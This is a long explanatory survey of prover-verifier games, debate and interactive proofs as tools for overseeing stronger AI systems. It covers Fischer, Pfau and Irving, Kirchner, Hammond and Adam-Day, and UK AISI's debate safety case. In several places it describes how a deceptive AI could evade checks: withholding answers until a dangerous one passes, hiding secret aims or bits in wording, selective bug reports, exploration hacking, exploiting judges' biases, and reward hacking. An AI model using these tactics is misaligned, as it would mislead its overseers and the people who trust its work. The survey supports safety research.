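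With 1,000 solutions, the verifier uses 11 constraints. Any given solution passes all of them with probability 1/2048, and any given pair both pass with probability 1/2048². The chance that a particular solution passes and all the others fail is therefore at least

1/2048 × (1 − 999/2048).

Adding this up over all 1,000 solutions gives about 1/4. In general, if the number of solutions is between 2^(k−2) and 2^(k−1), k constraints leave exactly one with probability at least 1/8. A verifier that doesn't know the number of solutions has to try different values of k.

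An honest prover must often report that no solution passes. With 11 constraints and 1,000 solutions, this happens more than half the time, and the verifier then draws new constraints. A dishonest prover can exploit these retries by claiming that no solution passes until its preferred one does. The verifier can't check the claim, because a failed search has no witness. If the verifier stops after 50 attempts, a prover that wants one particular solution has about a 2.4% chance of getting it accepted. But if half of the solutions suit the prover, it needs on average only about twice as many attempts as an honest one.

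Another approach is to choose one solution in advance as canonical, such as the lexicographically first, and make the prover show that it has sent that one. Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden call this a pseudo-deterministic interactive proof. With high probability, the verifier either outputs the canonical solution or rejects, whatever the prover does. They found such a proof for graph isomorphism that uses only a constant number of messages.

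One way to see why this is possible is to use the earlier protocol for showing that two graphs differ. The lexicographically first renumbering is the valid one that sends point 1 to the smallest possible number, then point 2 to the smallest number possible given that choice, and so on. For example, to show that no valid renumbering sends point 1 to 3, the prover marks point 1 in the first graph and point 3 in the second, then proves that the marked graphs are not isomorphic. For two graphs with 20 points each, the prover needs at most 190 such proofs and can give them all at once.

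Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden showed that a constant number of messages isn't enough for the hardest problems in NP, such as satisfiability, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. With more messages, the prover can send an assignment and use sum-check to prove that the number of satisfying assignments before it is 0. As before, the verifier needs the exact formula, so this doesn't help when a person has to judge which answers are acceptable.

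### Making dangerous answers unlikely

It may be enough to remove the dangerous answers and let the prover choose among the rest. Simon Fischer proposes this in *How to safely use an optimizer* (2024) for an untrusted system that searches for good solutions. The verifier picks a random hash function with m possible values and accepts only answers that hash to one chosen value. Suppose a trillion answers are good enough, a million of those are dangerous, and m is a billion:

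- A dangerous answer survives with probability at most 10⁶/10⁹, or 0.1%.
- No good answer at all survives with probability at most 10⁹/10¹², also 0.1%.
- About 1,000 answers survive on average.

The second bound requires only that the hash values of any two answers be independent. The number of surviving answers then has a variance below its mean, so the bound follows from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the probability that a random quantity is far from its mean.

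The verifier has to choose m without knowing how many answers are good or dangerous. If it sets m too high and gets no answer, it may lower m and ask again. Fischer warns that a deceptive system could hold back good answers until m is low enough for a dangerous one to survive. Comparing several systems might expose this, unless they all use the same strategy. AISI's research agenda lists the same weakness among its open problems.

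One commenter argued that dangerous answers don't have to be rare. In the commenter's example, a plan for finding a cancer cure needs a database. Two common database programs would work equally well, but people often leave one open to the internet with its default password, and the AI's weights could leak that way. The choice between the two programs is a single bit. Another commenter replied that a prover left with two random plans can only choose between those plans, so it can't set whichever bit it likes.

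The reply is right, but it helps only if very few plans survive. If half of all valid plans use the leaky database, a random plan uses it half the time. A prover that can choose between two random plans can raise that probability to 3/4, and one that can choose among 1,000 is practically certain to find a leaky plan. Fischer answered the objection by saying that the method is meant for goals where most good answers are safe, and that ordinary security mistakes are easier to guard against than a superintelligent adversary.

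### Why hashing fails for free text

In *Unexploitable search*, Pfau and Irving (2025) study the same freedom in open-ended work such as coding and research advice. They focus on tasks where no single answer can cause a catastrophe, but an AI could pursue a hidden aim over many answers. For example, an AI asked which experiments to run might give sound advice each time but never mention what the researchers have overlooked.

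They define the problem with a score R(x, y) between 0 and 1 for answer y to task x. The AI must keep its average score within some small ε of what a near-optimal AI would achieve. Within that limit, it could use its freedom in two ways:

- It has a second, secret score S(x, y) and chooses answers that also do well on S.
- It has some extra bits z that have nothing to do with the task, and chooses answers from which someone else can recover z.

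The definition based on a secret score S is closer to what people worry about, but a designer doesn't know S. The definition based on extra bits doesn't require knowing S, and an AI whose answers can carry hardly any extra information will also find it hard to optimise a secret score. The aim is to design a training game whose approximate equilibria prevent the AI from sending extra information, or at least from optimising a secret score, without lowering the average score much.

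Hashing the answer doesn't achieve this when the answer is free text. A program with 1,000 places where the writer can choose between two variable names, comments or ways of spacing has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ versions that all do the same thing. If the verifier requires a particular 20-bit hash, a model can keep its chosen program and reword it about a million times until one version passes. AISI gives this as the reason a restriction has to apply to the substance of an answer and not its wording. To rule out every version of the program, the hash would need more than 1,000 bits, and Pfau and Irving point out that there is no efficient way to find answers that meet such a strict constraint.

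Rewarding a model for varied output has a similar problem. A model that chose every answer with probability proportional to its score would have no room for a hidden aim, but finding such a model is too hard in practice. A partly trained model can make its output more varied just by changing variable names, which doesn't make the output any safer.

### A game that punishes predictable choices

Pfau and Irving propose a game between two models, Alice and Bob:

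1. Bob picks a rule that labels some answers as evil, and keeps it secret.
2. Alice sends an answer.
3. If the rule doesn't label her answer as evil, Alice wins.
4. Otherwise, Bob wins if he can produce an answer that scores about as well and isn't evil by his rule.

Suppose eight routes are all shorter than ten kilometres, and Alice always sends the one past her own shop. Even without knowing about the shop, Bob learns to label that route as evil, sends another, and wins every time. If Alice sends it half the time, Bob wins half the time. Her best strategy is to pick all eight equally often, which limits Bob to one win in eight.

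With unlimited computing power and answers that are either acceptable or not, the game has only one equilibrium, in which Alice chooses uniformly among the acceptable answers and Bob labels one of them at random. Pfau and Irving then add the symmetry assumption that near every bad answer there is a good one with a similar score. This holds, for instance, if each bad answer is a good one with a subtle, removable flaw. They conclude that at least half of Alice's answers will be good.

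That conclusion needs a stronger assumption than the one stated, namely that each bad answer has a good neighbour that no other bad answer shares. Suppose one clean program has 99 flawed versions that score just as well. Every flawed version has a good neighbour, but a uniform choice among the 100 programs is good only 1% of the time.

Maximizing the variety of answers would also lead to a random choice among all acceptable answers, but it is intractable. Pfau and Irving hope the game will be easier to train, because the designer can limit Bob's rules. For example, a rule can be a short prompt that labels an answer as evil if a language model assigns it a lower probability after reading the prompt. No short prompt describes an arbitrary renaming of variables, so Bob would focus on differences that matter more. One risk is that Bob shares Alice's hidden aims and avoids exposing her.

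A commenter found the target of one half alarming. If Bob can use a rule that picks out evil answers, he can probably also use its reverse, which labels good answers as evil. Alice would then lose by always being good, and the game would train a harmless model to misbehave half the time. The reply was that the ideal random choice would almost always be good, because bad answers are a small share of the acceptable ones, so always being good would be close to the equilibrium. The commenter answered that this relies on the ideal that the limited set of rules was supposed to replace.

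The discussion ended with the more modest claim that the game might keep a model from always giving the same kind of answer, or make it hard for a model to serve the same hidden aim across many tasks. Harmful answers would be rare overall only if nearly all of Bob's rules pushed towards good answers. The reply conceded that this condition probably fails for backdoors in code when the rules are prompts.

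The same commenter preferred to penalise a model for straying from what a human would do. A person continues a piece of work from some point, a second AI learns to imitate these continuations, and training penalises the first model for steps to which the second gives a low probability. This directly discourages strange choices, but it ties the model to human ability and requires a steady supply of new human work. Pfau and Irving did not want to assume either for advanced AI research.

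They also described a test that would persuade them. It involves training a model to write code with security holes, then training it on the game and checking whether the rate of holes falls back to normal in a reasonable number of steps. The AISI agenda still lists the problem as open. It also includes a weaker goal than removing the free choices, which is to prove that a system isn't using them.

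### Steering by staying silent

Even if every question has exactly one right answer, the prover can choose which questions to answer. With 100 questions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ sets it could leave unanswered, so its choice can carry up to 100 bits.

Selective help can also lead the verifier to a bad decision. Suppose a company has to choose between two programs, each with ten serious bugs, and asks an AI to find the bugs. The AI reports all ten in one program and only two in the other, with an input that triggers each bug. All twelve reports are correct, and anyone can confirm them. The company buys the program with two known bugs, as the AI intended.

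A verifier can sometimes tell that a prover is holding back. If yes and no answers both have short witnesses, as with the question of whether 8051 has a divisor below 80, and the prover is strong enough to find either one, then sending neither shows that it is withholding a witness. The verifier has no such test for bugs, because showing that a program has no more bugs can be far harder than finding one. A rival prover that wants the other program to win could report the eight missing bugs if it can find them.

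Changing how the company interprets the AI's silence doesn't solve the problem. If the company refused to buy any program that the AI hadn't proved safe, the AI could get a program rejected by withholding its proof of safety.

The verifier can instead make help all or nothing, as the class YP\* does for all inputs of one length. It might ask 100 questions at once and discard every answer if any is missing. The prover then chooses only whether to help, so it controls one bit instead of 100. But an honest prover that can answer each question with 99% probability, independently, would answer all 100 only 37% of the time.

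## Training neural networks as provers and verifiers

Nobody can write an exact formula for "this program does what the customer wanted", so a protocol like sum-check can't verify that claim. One alternative is to train two neural networks, a prover and a verifier, and hope that the verifier learns a checking procedure. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) set this up as a game in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*.

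For a yes/no question, the prover's strategy is a rule that turns each input into a message. The verifier's strategy is a rule that turns an input and a message into a probability that the answer is yes. Each player tries to keep its own loss low:

- The verifier's loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct answer.
- The prover's loss is −log₂ of the probability the verifier gave to yes, whether or not yes is correct.

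The loss is 0 for a probability of 100%, 1 for 50%, and about 6.6 for 1%. Both players have the same objective when the correct answer is yes, but the prover gains by misleading the verifier when it is no.

### Which player should commit first?

Suppose a sealed envelope holds a card that is red half the time, and the prover wants the verifier to believe that it is red. The prover can adopt a policy of always opening the envelope or of never opening it. To keep the losses finite, the verifier's probabilities have to stay between 1% and 99%. If the prover commits first, the verifier replies as well as it can:

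| Prover's policy | Verifier's probability of red | Prover's average loss | Verifier's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| always open | 99% if the card is red, 1% if not | 3.33 | 0.01 |
| never open | 50% | 1 | 1 |

The prover does better by never opening the envelope, so the verifier gets no information. If the verifier instead commits first, to 99% if it sees a red card and 1% otherwise, the prover's loss is still 3.33 if it always opens the envelope but 6.64 if it never does, so it opens the envelope.

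Anil and colleagues use an equivalent example without the limits on the probabilities, in which an informative prover's loss is infinite. They compare eight orders of play, which differ in who commits first and when the players learn the question. The verifier has to commit to a rule before it sees the question. Otherwise it can choose "always say yes" whenever yes is correct, without checking anything.

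If the verifier commits to a strategy first and the question comes later, a pair of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when it forms a complete and sound proof system. If both players commit at the same time, every complete and sound system is still an equilibrium, but bad equilibria also exist. In one, the verifier ignores all messages and the prover has no reason to send useful ones.

The theorem assumes that the verifier can choose a perfectly complete and sound strategy. It therefore shows which order of play leads to a good verifier if one exists, but it doesn't show that a small network can be one.

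In one experiment by Anil and colleagues, the verifier had to decide whether a plus sign in a 10 × 10 image was blue, but could look at only part of the image. The prover learned to send the location of the blue plus or, if there wasn't one, of the most convincing patch. The researchers then froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it. The verifier rejected every false claim, and it still rejected 99% when an optimiser adjusted the messages directly. Another verifier, trained with a prover that always helped, accepted every false claim. (The paper's tables label these figures "precision", but they only make sense as specificity, the text's term for the share of false claims rejected.) The results come from the best of four training runs.

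### School mathematics and the legibility tax

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues applied the game to OpenAI's GPT-4 family of language models and grade-school mathematics problems. They wanted solutions to be legible, meaning easy for a reader to check. Depending on its prompt, one prover model played either a helpful role, in which training rewarded correct solutions that convinced the verifier, or a sneaky role, in which training rewarded incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute.

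Each round had two steps:

1. Train a new verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. Train a new prover against that verifier, until the sneaky solutions score as well as the correct ones.

Over the rounds, the prover needed more and more training to find incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier, and its mistakes became subtler. In one late example, two flatmates have to paint 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet a gallon. The sneaky prover calculates 1,150/400 as 3.25, rounds this up to four gallons, and concludes that each flatmate owes $100. The correct quotient is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each owes $75.

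Kirchner and colleagues also asked 75 people to judge solutions, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper, and collected 15,983 judgements. A prover trained only for correct answers became very accurate, but its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible, and people judged them more slowly and less accurately. When training used the game instead, people's speed and accuracy improved over the rounds. By the end, the helpful prover solved many more problems than the starting model, and its solutions were just as easy to judge.

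The prover trained for legibility solved fewer problems than the prover trained only for correctness. This loss of accuracy is called the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two provers' accuracies at 60% and 80%, a tax of 20 percentage points.

Kirchner and colleagues also report that people got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes as training went on. The evidence for this is weaker because it comes from a pilot in which ten people judged the rounds in order over about a month, and practice or fatigue could have affected the results.

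Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. When the verifier had the same compute as the prover, it didn't become harder to fool, perhaps because a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a model so similar to itself.

Kirchner and colleagues tested the verifiers further by training separate sneaky provers in three ways. After the first round, none of these provers managed within 8,000 training steps to fool a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Two of the three could still fool the smaller verifier from the main experiment until round 4. Kirchner and colleagues call these tests "far from complete".

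### Letting a second model write the explanation

Kim and Lee try to avoid the tax by splitting the prover into two models. They train a solver only for correct answers, then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work to make it easier to check. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it receives the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one.

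In theory, if the verifier commits first, the game is at equilibrium exactly when the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier accepts every translation with a correct answer and rejects every solution with a wrong one, whoever wrote it. The solver can still be wrong at equilibrium, but then the verifier rejects the translation. As in the earlier theorem, the proof assumes that a perfect verifier is available.

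Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat as the solver and translator, and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier. These are small models from 2023 and 2024. On 1,024 test problems, the results were:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, but this is less impressive given that its prompt included that answer and an instruction to end with it. The comparison with the ordinary game may also be unfair, because the prover in that game had no room to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee suggest this may be another cause of the tax.

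Kim and Lee did no human study to test whether the translations are easier to check, and their sample outputs give some reason for doubt. In one problem, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the solver must find the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator writes that the first day's figure is 42, the second day's is 3 × 42 = 126, and the answer is 168, leaving out the addition. The sneaky translator writes the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. A reader has to do the missing addition to tell which solution is correct.

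The training also differs from the theorem, in which the faithful translator gains by convincing the verifier even when the solver is wrong. Kim and Lee penalise the translator for being unusually convincing in those cases, and applying that penalty requires knowing the correct answers.

### Verifiers that learn to ask questions

In all these games, the prover sends one message and the verifier can't reply. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) let the two exchange messages over several rounds, as in the interactive proofs described earlier. They call a protocol valid if its highest error probability on yes-instances and its highest error probability on no-instances add up to less than 1. Repeating the protocol can then make both errors small.

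They also point out a weakness in the original game. Anil and colleagues' theorem requires a verifier that never makes a mistake. If the verifier can make mistakes, an equilibrium no longer guarantees a valid protocol. The proof of this contains an error, since the prover in its supposed equilibrium would do better by sending a different message, but a simpler example shows that the conclusion is right.

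Suppose 60% of the programs a verifier checks are good Python programs, 10% are good Fortran programs, and 30% are bad. The verifier has time to run only one of two tests. Both reject every bad program, but test A also rejects good Fortran programs, and test B also rejects good Python programs. If the verifier picks a test by tossing a coin, it accepts each good program half the time and never accepts a bad one, so its protocol is valid.

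But the verifier in the original game minimises its average loss, which here means using test A 75% of the time and otherwise accepting without testing. It then accepts good Fortran programs and bad programs at the same rate, 25%, so running it repeatedly cannot distinguish them. This has little effect on the average loss because Fortran programs are rare.

Hammond and Adam-Day therefore make the verifier minimise its worst errors instead of its average loss. With this change, the approximate equilibria of the verifier-first game are exactly the valid protocols. However, they set the allowed approximation so that the two errors add up to less than 1, which is close to assuming the result. Training is the hard part because it uses only a sample of inputs, and the network's worst error may be on an input outside that sample.

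They compared five main protocols. The last column gives the class each would reach with ideal players:

| Protocol | Provers | Exchange | Ideal class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prover-verifier game | one | one message | NP |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier | one helpful, one unhelpful; a random one sends the message | one message | MA |
| Debate | two, opposed | conversation | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof | one | conversation | PSPACE |
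| Multi-prover version | two, cooperating but separated | conversation | NEXP |

In the first experiment, the networks had to decide whether two graphs of about ten points were isomorphic. When the verifier could converse with one prover, it learned to do this almost perfectly. The original game, debate and the multi-prover version brought no improvement. A simple strategy for the task is to pick a point in one graph and ask the prover for a matching point in the other. A verifier that can't ask questions can't use this strategy, and Hammond and Adam-Day think the strategy is harder to learn with two provers. The prover helped most when the verifier was too small to solve the task alone.

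The second experiment tested the protocols on finding bugs in Python programs. For each programming problem, the researchers took two human solutions and had a language model insert a subtle bug into one, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o served as the provers and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Every protocol did better than a verifier trained alone. The neural interactive proof and its multi-prover version gained the most, about 11%. The multi-prover version also had the fewest programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts.

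Some of the 11% may come from the training method rather than the provers. The models trained only on conversations in which the verifier had guessed right, and this made the verifier trained without a prover reject too many programs. It became much more accurate when Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of its guesses with the correct labels. The change also reduced repeated failures in every protocol, and debate did particularly well.

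Hammond and Adam-Day warn that their method doesn't guarantee safety in its current form. They also point out that such games train a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, a skill it might later use on people.

### Training only the prover

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues train the prover and leave the verifier fixed. The verifier is an algorithm that people wrote and proved sound, so no prover can make it accept a wrong answer with probability above the soundness error s.

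Only the prover's success depends on training. A model is β-self-proving if, for inputs drawn from a given distribution, it produces an answer and convinces the verifier to accept it with probability at least β. The model's answer must therefore be correct with probability at least β − s, where s is the verifier's soundness error.

More importantly, as with a program checker, the user can check each answer and doesn't have to rely on the model's average score.

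Greatest common divisors are a simple example. For 91 and 35, a model can answer 7 and supply the numbers 2 and −5 as proof. The verifier checks that 7 divides both 91 and 35 and that 2 × 91 − 5 × 35 = 7. The equation implies that any common divisor of 91 and 35 also divides 7, so none is larger than 7. A wrong answer can never pass this check, so the soundness error s is 0.

Amit and colleagues describe two ways to train such a model. In transcript learning, the model imitates records of interactions that the verifier accepted. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, it interacts with the verifier, and training reinforces the interactions that the verifier accepts. In their experiment on greatest common divisors, the best model proved 96% of its answers after learning from annotated transcripts, according to Papernotes' *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, a summary of the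 paper. A check like the one above never accepts a wrong answer, so in the other 4% of cases the user is simply left without a verified answer.

The method needs a sound verifier for the task, and nobody has one for checking whether a result is what a customer wanted. Amit and colleagues note that their second method has since spread widely as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The guarantee carries over only if the verifier is sound. A set of test cases, for example, can pass a program that fails on some other input.

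### How much does a failed attack prove?

The error bound for sum-check covers every message a prover could send, whereas a test of a trained verifier covers only the messages that were tried. If a verifier rejects all of 1,000 false solutions sampled at random from one prover, we can be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than about 0.3% of that prover's false solutions. As with the retries discussed earlier, a prover that keeps trying may still find a false solution that the verifier accepts. Training a prover against the verifier finds such solutions far more efficiently than random sampling, and a different prover may make mistakes that were not in the verifier's training data.

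*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) studies a guarantee for verifiers that learn from examples. For most problems drawn from a fixed distribution, the verifier accepts no false reasoning, although it may reject some correct reasoning. This holds whatever argument the prover writes, but it may fail if the prover can also influence which problems the verifier gets. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) considers a verifier that keeps learning from an oracle's feedback while the provers adapt to it. AISI lists as open questions which guarantees prover-verifier games can provide, and how closely the problems they cover match those in real use.

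Researchers sometimes replace a sound verifier with a learned one to save time. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) trains language models to predict whether the proof checker Lean would accept a proof, and uses their predictions as rewards in reinforcement learning. One way it reduces wrong acceptances is to have one model screen each proof before a second one evaluates it. Another is to sample five predictions from the second model and accept the proof only if at least four are positive.

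The five verdicts aren't independent because they all come from the same model, so a proof that exploits one of its blind spots could be accepted all five times. Running the finished proof through Lean itself would catch this.

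## Which assumptions hold when people supervise stronger models

The proof checker Lean can check a proof only after someone has written the claim as a formal statement. A person supervising an AI often wants to know something vaguer, such as whether a plan is safe. Debate lets a person judge such questions, but its guarantees assume that the person judges well and that training has taught the models to argue well.

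### Stating the claim

In *Theory and AI Alignment*, an October 2025 talk, Aaronson recalls that OpenAI's alignment team recruited him in 2022 because it wanted to know whether theorems such as IP = PSPACE, MIP = NEXP and the PCP theorem could help a weak but trustworthy verifier get the truth out of a powerful AI. His main objection is that these theorems need a mathematical statement to verify, and nobody knows how to write "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" in mathematics. He suggests that this may be 90% of the problem.

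In an earlier blog post, Aaronson wrote that AI safety researchers were keener on these theorems than he was, and that his own short answer was "maybe". He still hopes that work on debate will prove useful. In the talk he describes progress in alignment as almost entirely empirical, and fears that methods without a theoretical basis will fail against a superintelligence. After several years he has no systematic plan for applying theory, only separate problems where it might help.

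In one of those problems, a neural network outputs many numbers for each input, and the bad outcome is that all of them are negative. A single bad input is a witness, or proof, that the network can misbehave. Paul Christiano conjectures that a network that never misbehaves also has a short witness, which distinguishes it from a network with random weights. Aaronson is sceptical, because a network might avoid the bad outcome for reasons too complicated to summarise.

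Some everyday claims are already precise. For example, "This conference schedule has no conflicts" can be checked with a finite list of comparisons between times, rooms and speakers.

### Carrying out the checks

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, use the schedule to study a human verifier who makes mistakes. Each round of checking has two rates:

- q is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly.
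- c is the lowest chance that the person carries out the check correctly.

In the worst case, a false claim passes every check that the person gets wrong. Its chance of passing a round is then at most

1 − c(1 − q).

If a schedule has 100 requirements and violates one of them, a random check misses the violation 99% of the time, so q is 0.99. If the person is right 90% of the time, the bound is 0.991. The person rejects the schedule at the first failed check and accepts it once the product of the bounds for the checks so far falls to a chosen limit. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim stays within that limit, however the AI adapts its answers.

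For a limit of 5%, the schedule has to pass 332 random checks. But a person could mistakenly reject a correct schedule at any of them. If every human error led to such a rejection, a correct schedule would pass all 332 checks with probability below one in 10¹⁵. Checking each of the 100 requirements once would be far better.

Smaller checks work better when each one can expose any error. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways to review a claimed product of two 20 × 20 matrices, using the same total effort and arithmetic tool. Each review should accept a wrong product at most 5% of the time and a right one at least 90% of the time.

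| Review | Wrong product accepted, at most | Right product accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices once | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five rounds of Freivalds' test | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the set of five small tests meets both targets. With four tests, a person would accept too many wrong products, and with six they would reject too many right ones. However, Zhang and colleagues assumed the human error rates rather than measuring them in people. If the full multiplication required half as much attention as they assume, it would meet both targets too.

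The value of c also has to hold for every answer the AI might give, including accurate answers that it presents confusingly, so an average success rate from a study wouldn't establish it.

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which a weaker AI model questions a stronger one, though without the prescribed checks. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct first answers without a revision, and 15% of its wrong ones. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was right. A stronger pair did better on the same exam, where Gemini 3.1 Pro questioned GPT-5.5 and accepted 73% of its correct answers and 37% of its wrong ones.

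### Judging a debate

Experiments on debate usually compare it with a single adviser who argues for one answer. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped weaker judges when the debaters could quote from a passage that the judge couldn't read. The same year, Kenton and colleagues found smaller gains on tasks where the judge could see all the material. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that when the judge can't read the passage, some of the benefit may come from the quotations, which give the judge new evidence.

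Elasky and colleagues hid no information in their own experiment, which tested five pairs of models. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic based on the same model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In three of the pairs, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong ones.

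In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. It was about as good as the judge at telling right from wrong, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test both conditions before relying on a debate.

Later rebuttals had no measurable effect. In theory, longer debates can settle harder problems, but here a single critique provided nearly all the benefit.

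In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with a total of 507 people. Each person chose between two statements about a little-known technology, such as supersonic airliners, before and after reading an exchange. Each AI debater had three turns of at most 100 words. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

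These percentages come from groups of 92 and 80 people, and the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing. The nine-point gap in final scores alone could easily be chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) gives some independent support, finding that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing a single adviser. When the adviser disagreed with a person's initial belief, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%.

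In Carro and colleagues' tests of AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%.

### Errors that people share

Suppose eleven judges are each wrong on 10% of questions. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about three times in 10,000. If they are all wrong on the same 10% of questions, the majority is also wrong 10% of the time. A prover that can steer the discussion to those questions can then win every time.

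AISI warns that human biases are highly correlated, both between judges and over time. It lists a similar problem with evidence, in which an AI offers many arguments that look independent but come from one source. In the earlier drug example, 400 of 600 studies were positive. If 200 of the positive studies reanalysed the same trial, they would count as one, and the tally would be 201 to 200.

Adding judges seems to help only a little. In Carro and colleagues' panels, human groups that voted after a debate were right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% if confident votes counted for more. Individual judges in the same pool were right about 61% of the time.

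For AI judges, using different models mattered more than using more judges. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed panels from 58% to 64% but didn't help the identical ones.

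A debater can also exploit shared biases on purpose. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read one AI-written debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or repeated emphasis on early information. That side accused the real culprit in half of these debates. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

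Liu and colleagues kept only tricks that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so a typical attempt might have less effect. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, which could legitimately persuade someone.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how persuasive AI is when nobody argues back. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to AI raised the average donation by about 21p compared with a neutral chat, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7p.

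Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. When the researchers held it to human typing speed and message length, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. People could barely tell when claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that the other side had made things up. The effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, but a judge in a debate gives a verdict straight away, before the effect can fade.

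Policy opinions can't be scored as right or wrong, so Hackenburg and colleagues measured influence rather than error. In a debate, an opponent could also challenge the false claims, but 37 claims are a lot to answer in 100-word turns, and Carro and colleagues' encouraging results come from debates where both sides had to be brief.

UK AISI's alignment team proposes designing protocols for judges who are wrong on some small, unknown fraction of questions. The protocol would check whether errors on that fraction could change the result, and report uncertainty if they could. It would test for the error tolerance that single-prover protocols need, but cover the judge's mistakes as well as the prover's lies. The proposal still requires a limit on how often people are wrong about the questions the models give them.

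### Training the debaters

The theorems describe provers that play well, but training has to produce such provers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and a critic, played by the same model as the solver, received the rest.

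Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Training method | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Rewards based on the correct answers | 77.3% |

The gain in peak accuracy is small, but avoiding the later decline matters more, because on tasks without an answer key nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

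In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by capping objections at 150 words, which risked cutting off useful explanations. They think debate training probably leads players to exploit the judge unless the designer restricts them.

More training wouldn't necessarily solve this. If the judge rewards length, long-winded objections may be the best strategy, so training could reach an equilibrium of the actual game that differs from the one in the theorem.

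A model could also engage in exploration hacking, which means avoiding a strategy that would earn a high reward so that training doesn't reinforce it. Training then seems to have converged even though better play exists. UK AISI suggests freezing one debater and continuing to train its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly drops, that is evidence it wasn't holding back. UK AISI doesn't yet know a robust way to rule out exploration hacking.

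### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. In 2025, UK AISI's alignment team sketched one for an AI that a company trains through debate and uses for its own AI research. The argument has four premises:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best strategies in the game.
2. When they play that well, at most a small fraction ε of the system's answers are wrong.
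3. The error rate stays below ε during use, because training continues.
4. Errors that rare can't cause unacceptable harm.

If all four hold, the system is safe enough for this use. Mathematics can support parts of the argument, but each premise also needs other evidence:

| Premise | What a proof could show | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | debaters with realistic computing power can play this well | training has found these strategies, and neither debater is holding back |
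| 2 | the debate matches a far longer process that examines every argument | that process leads to the truth, and human judges have little systematic bias |
| 3 | continued training limits the total error | the company retrains often enough and on the right data |
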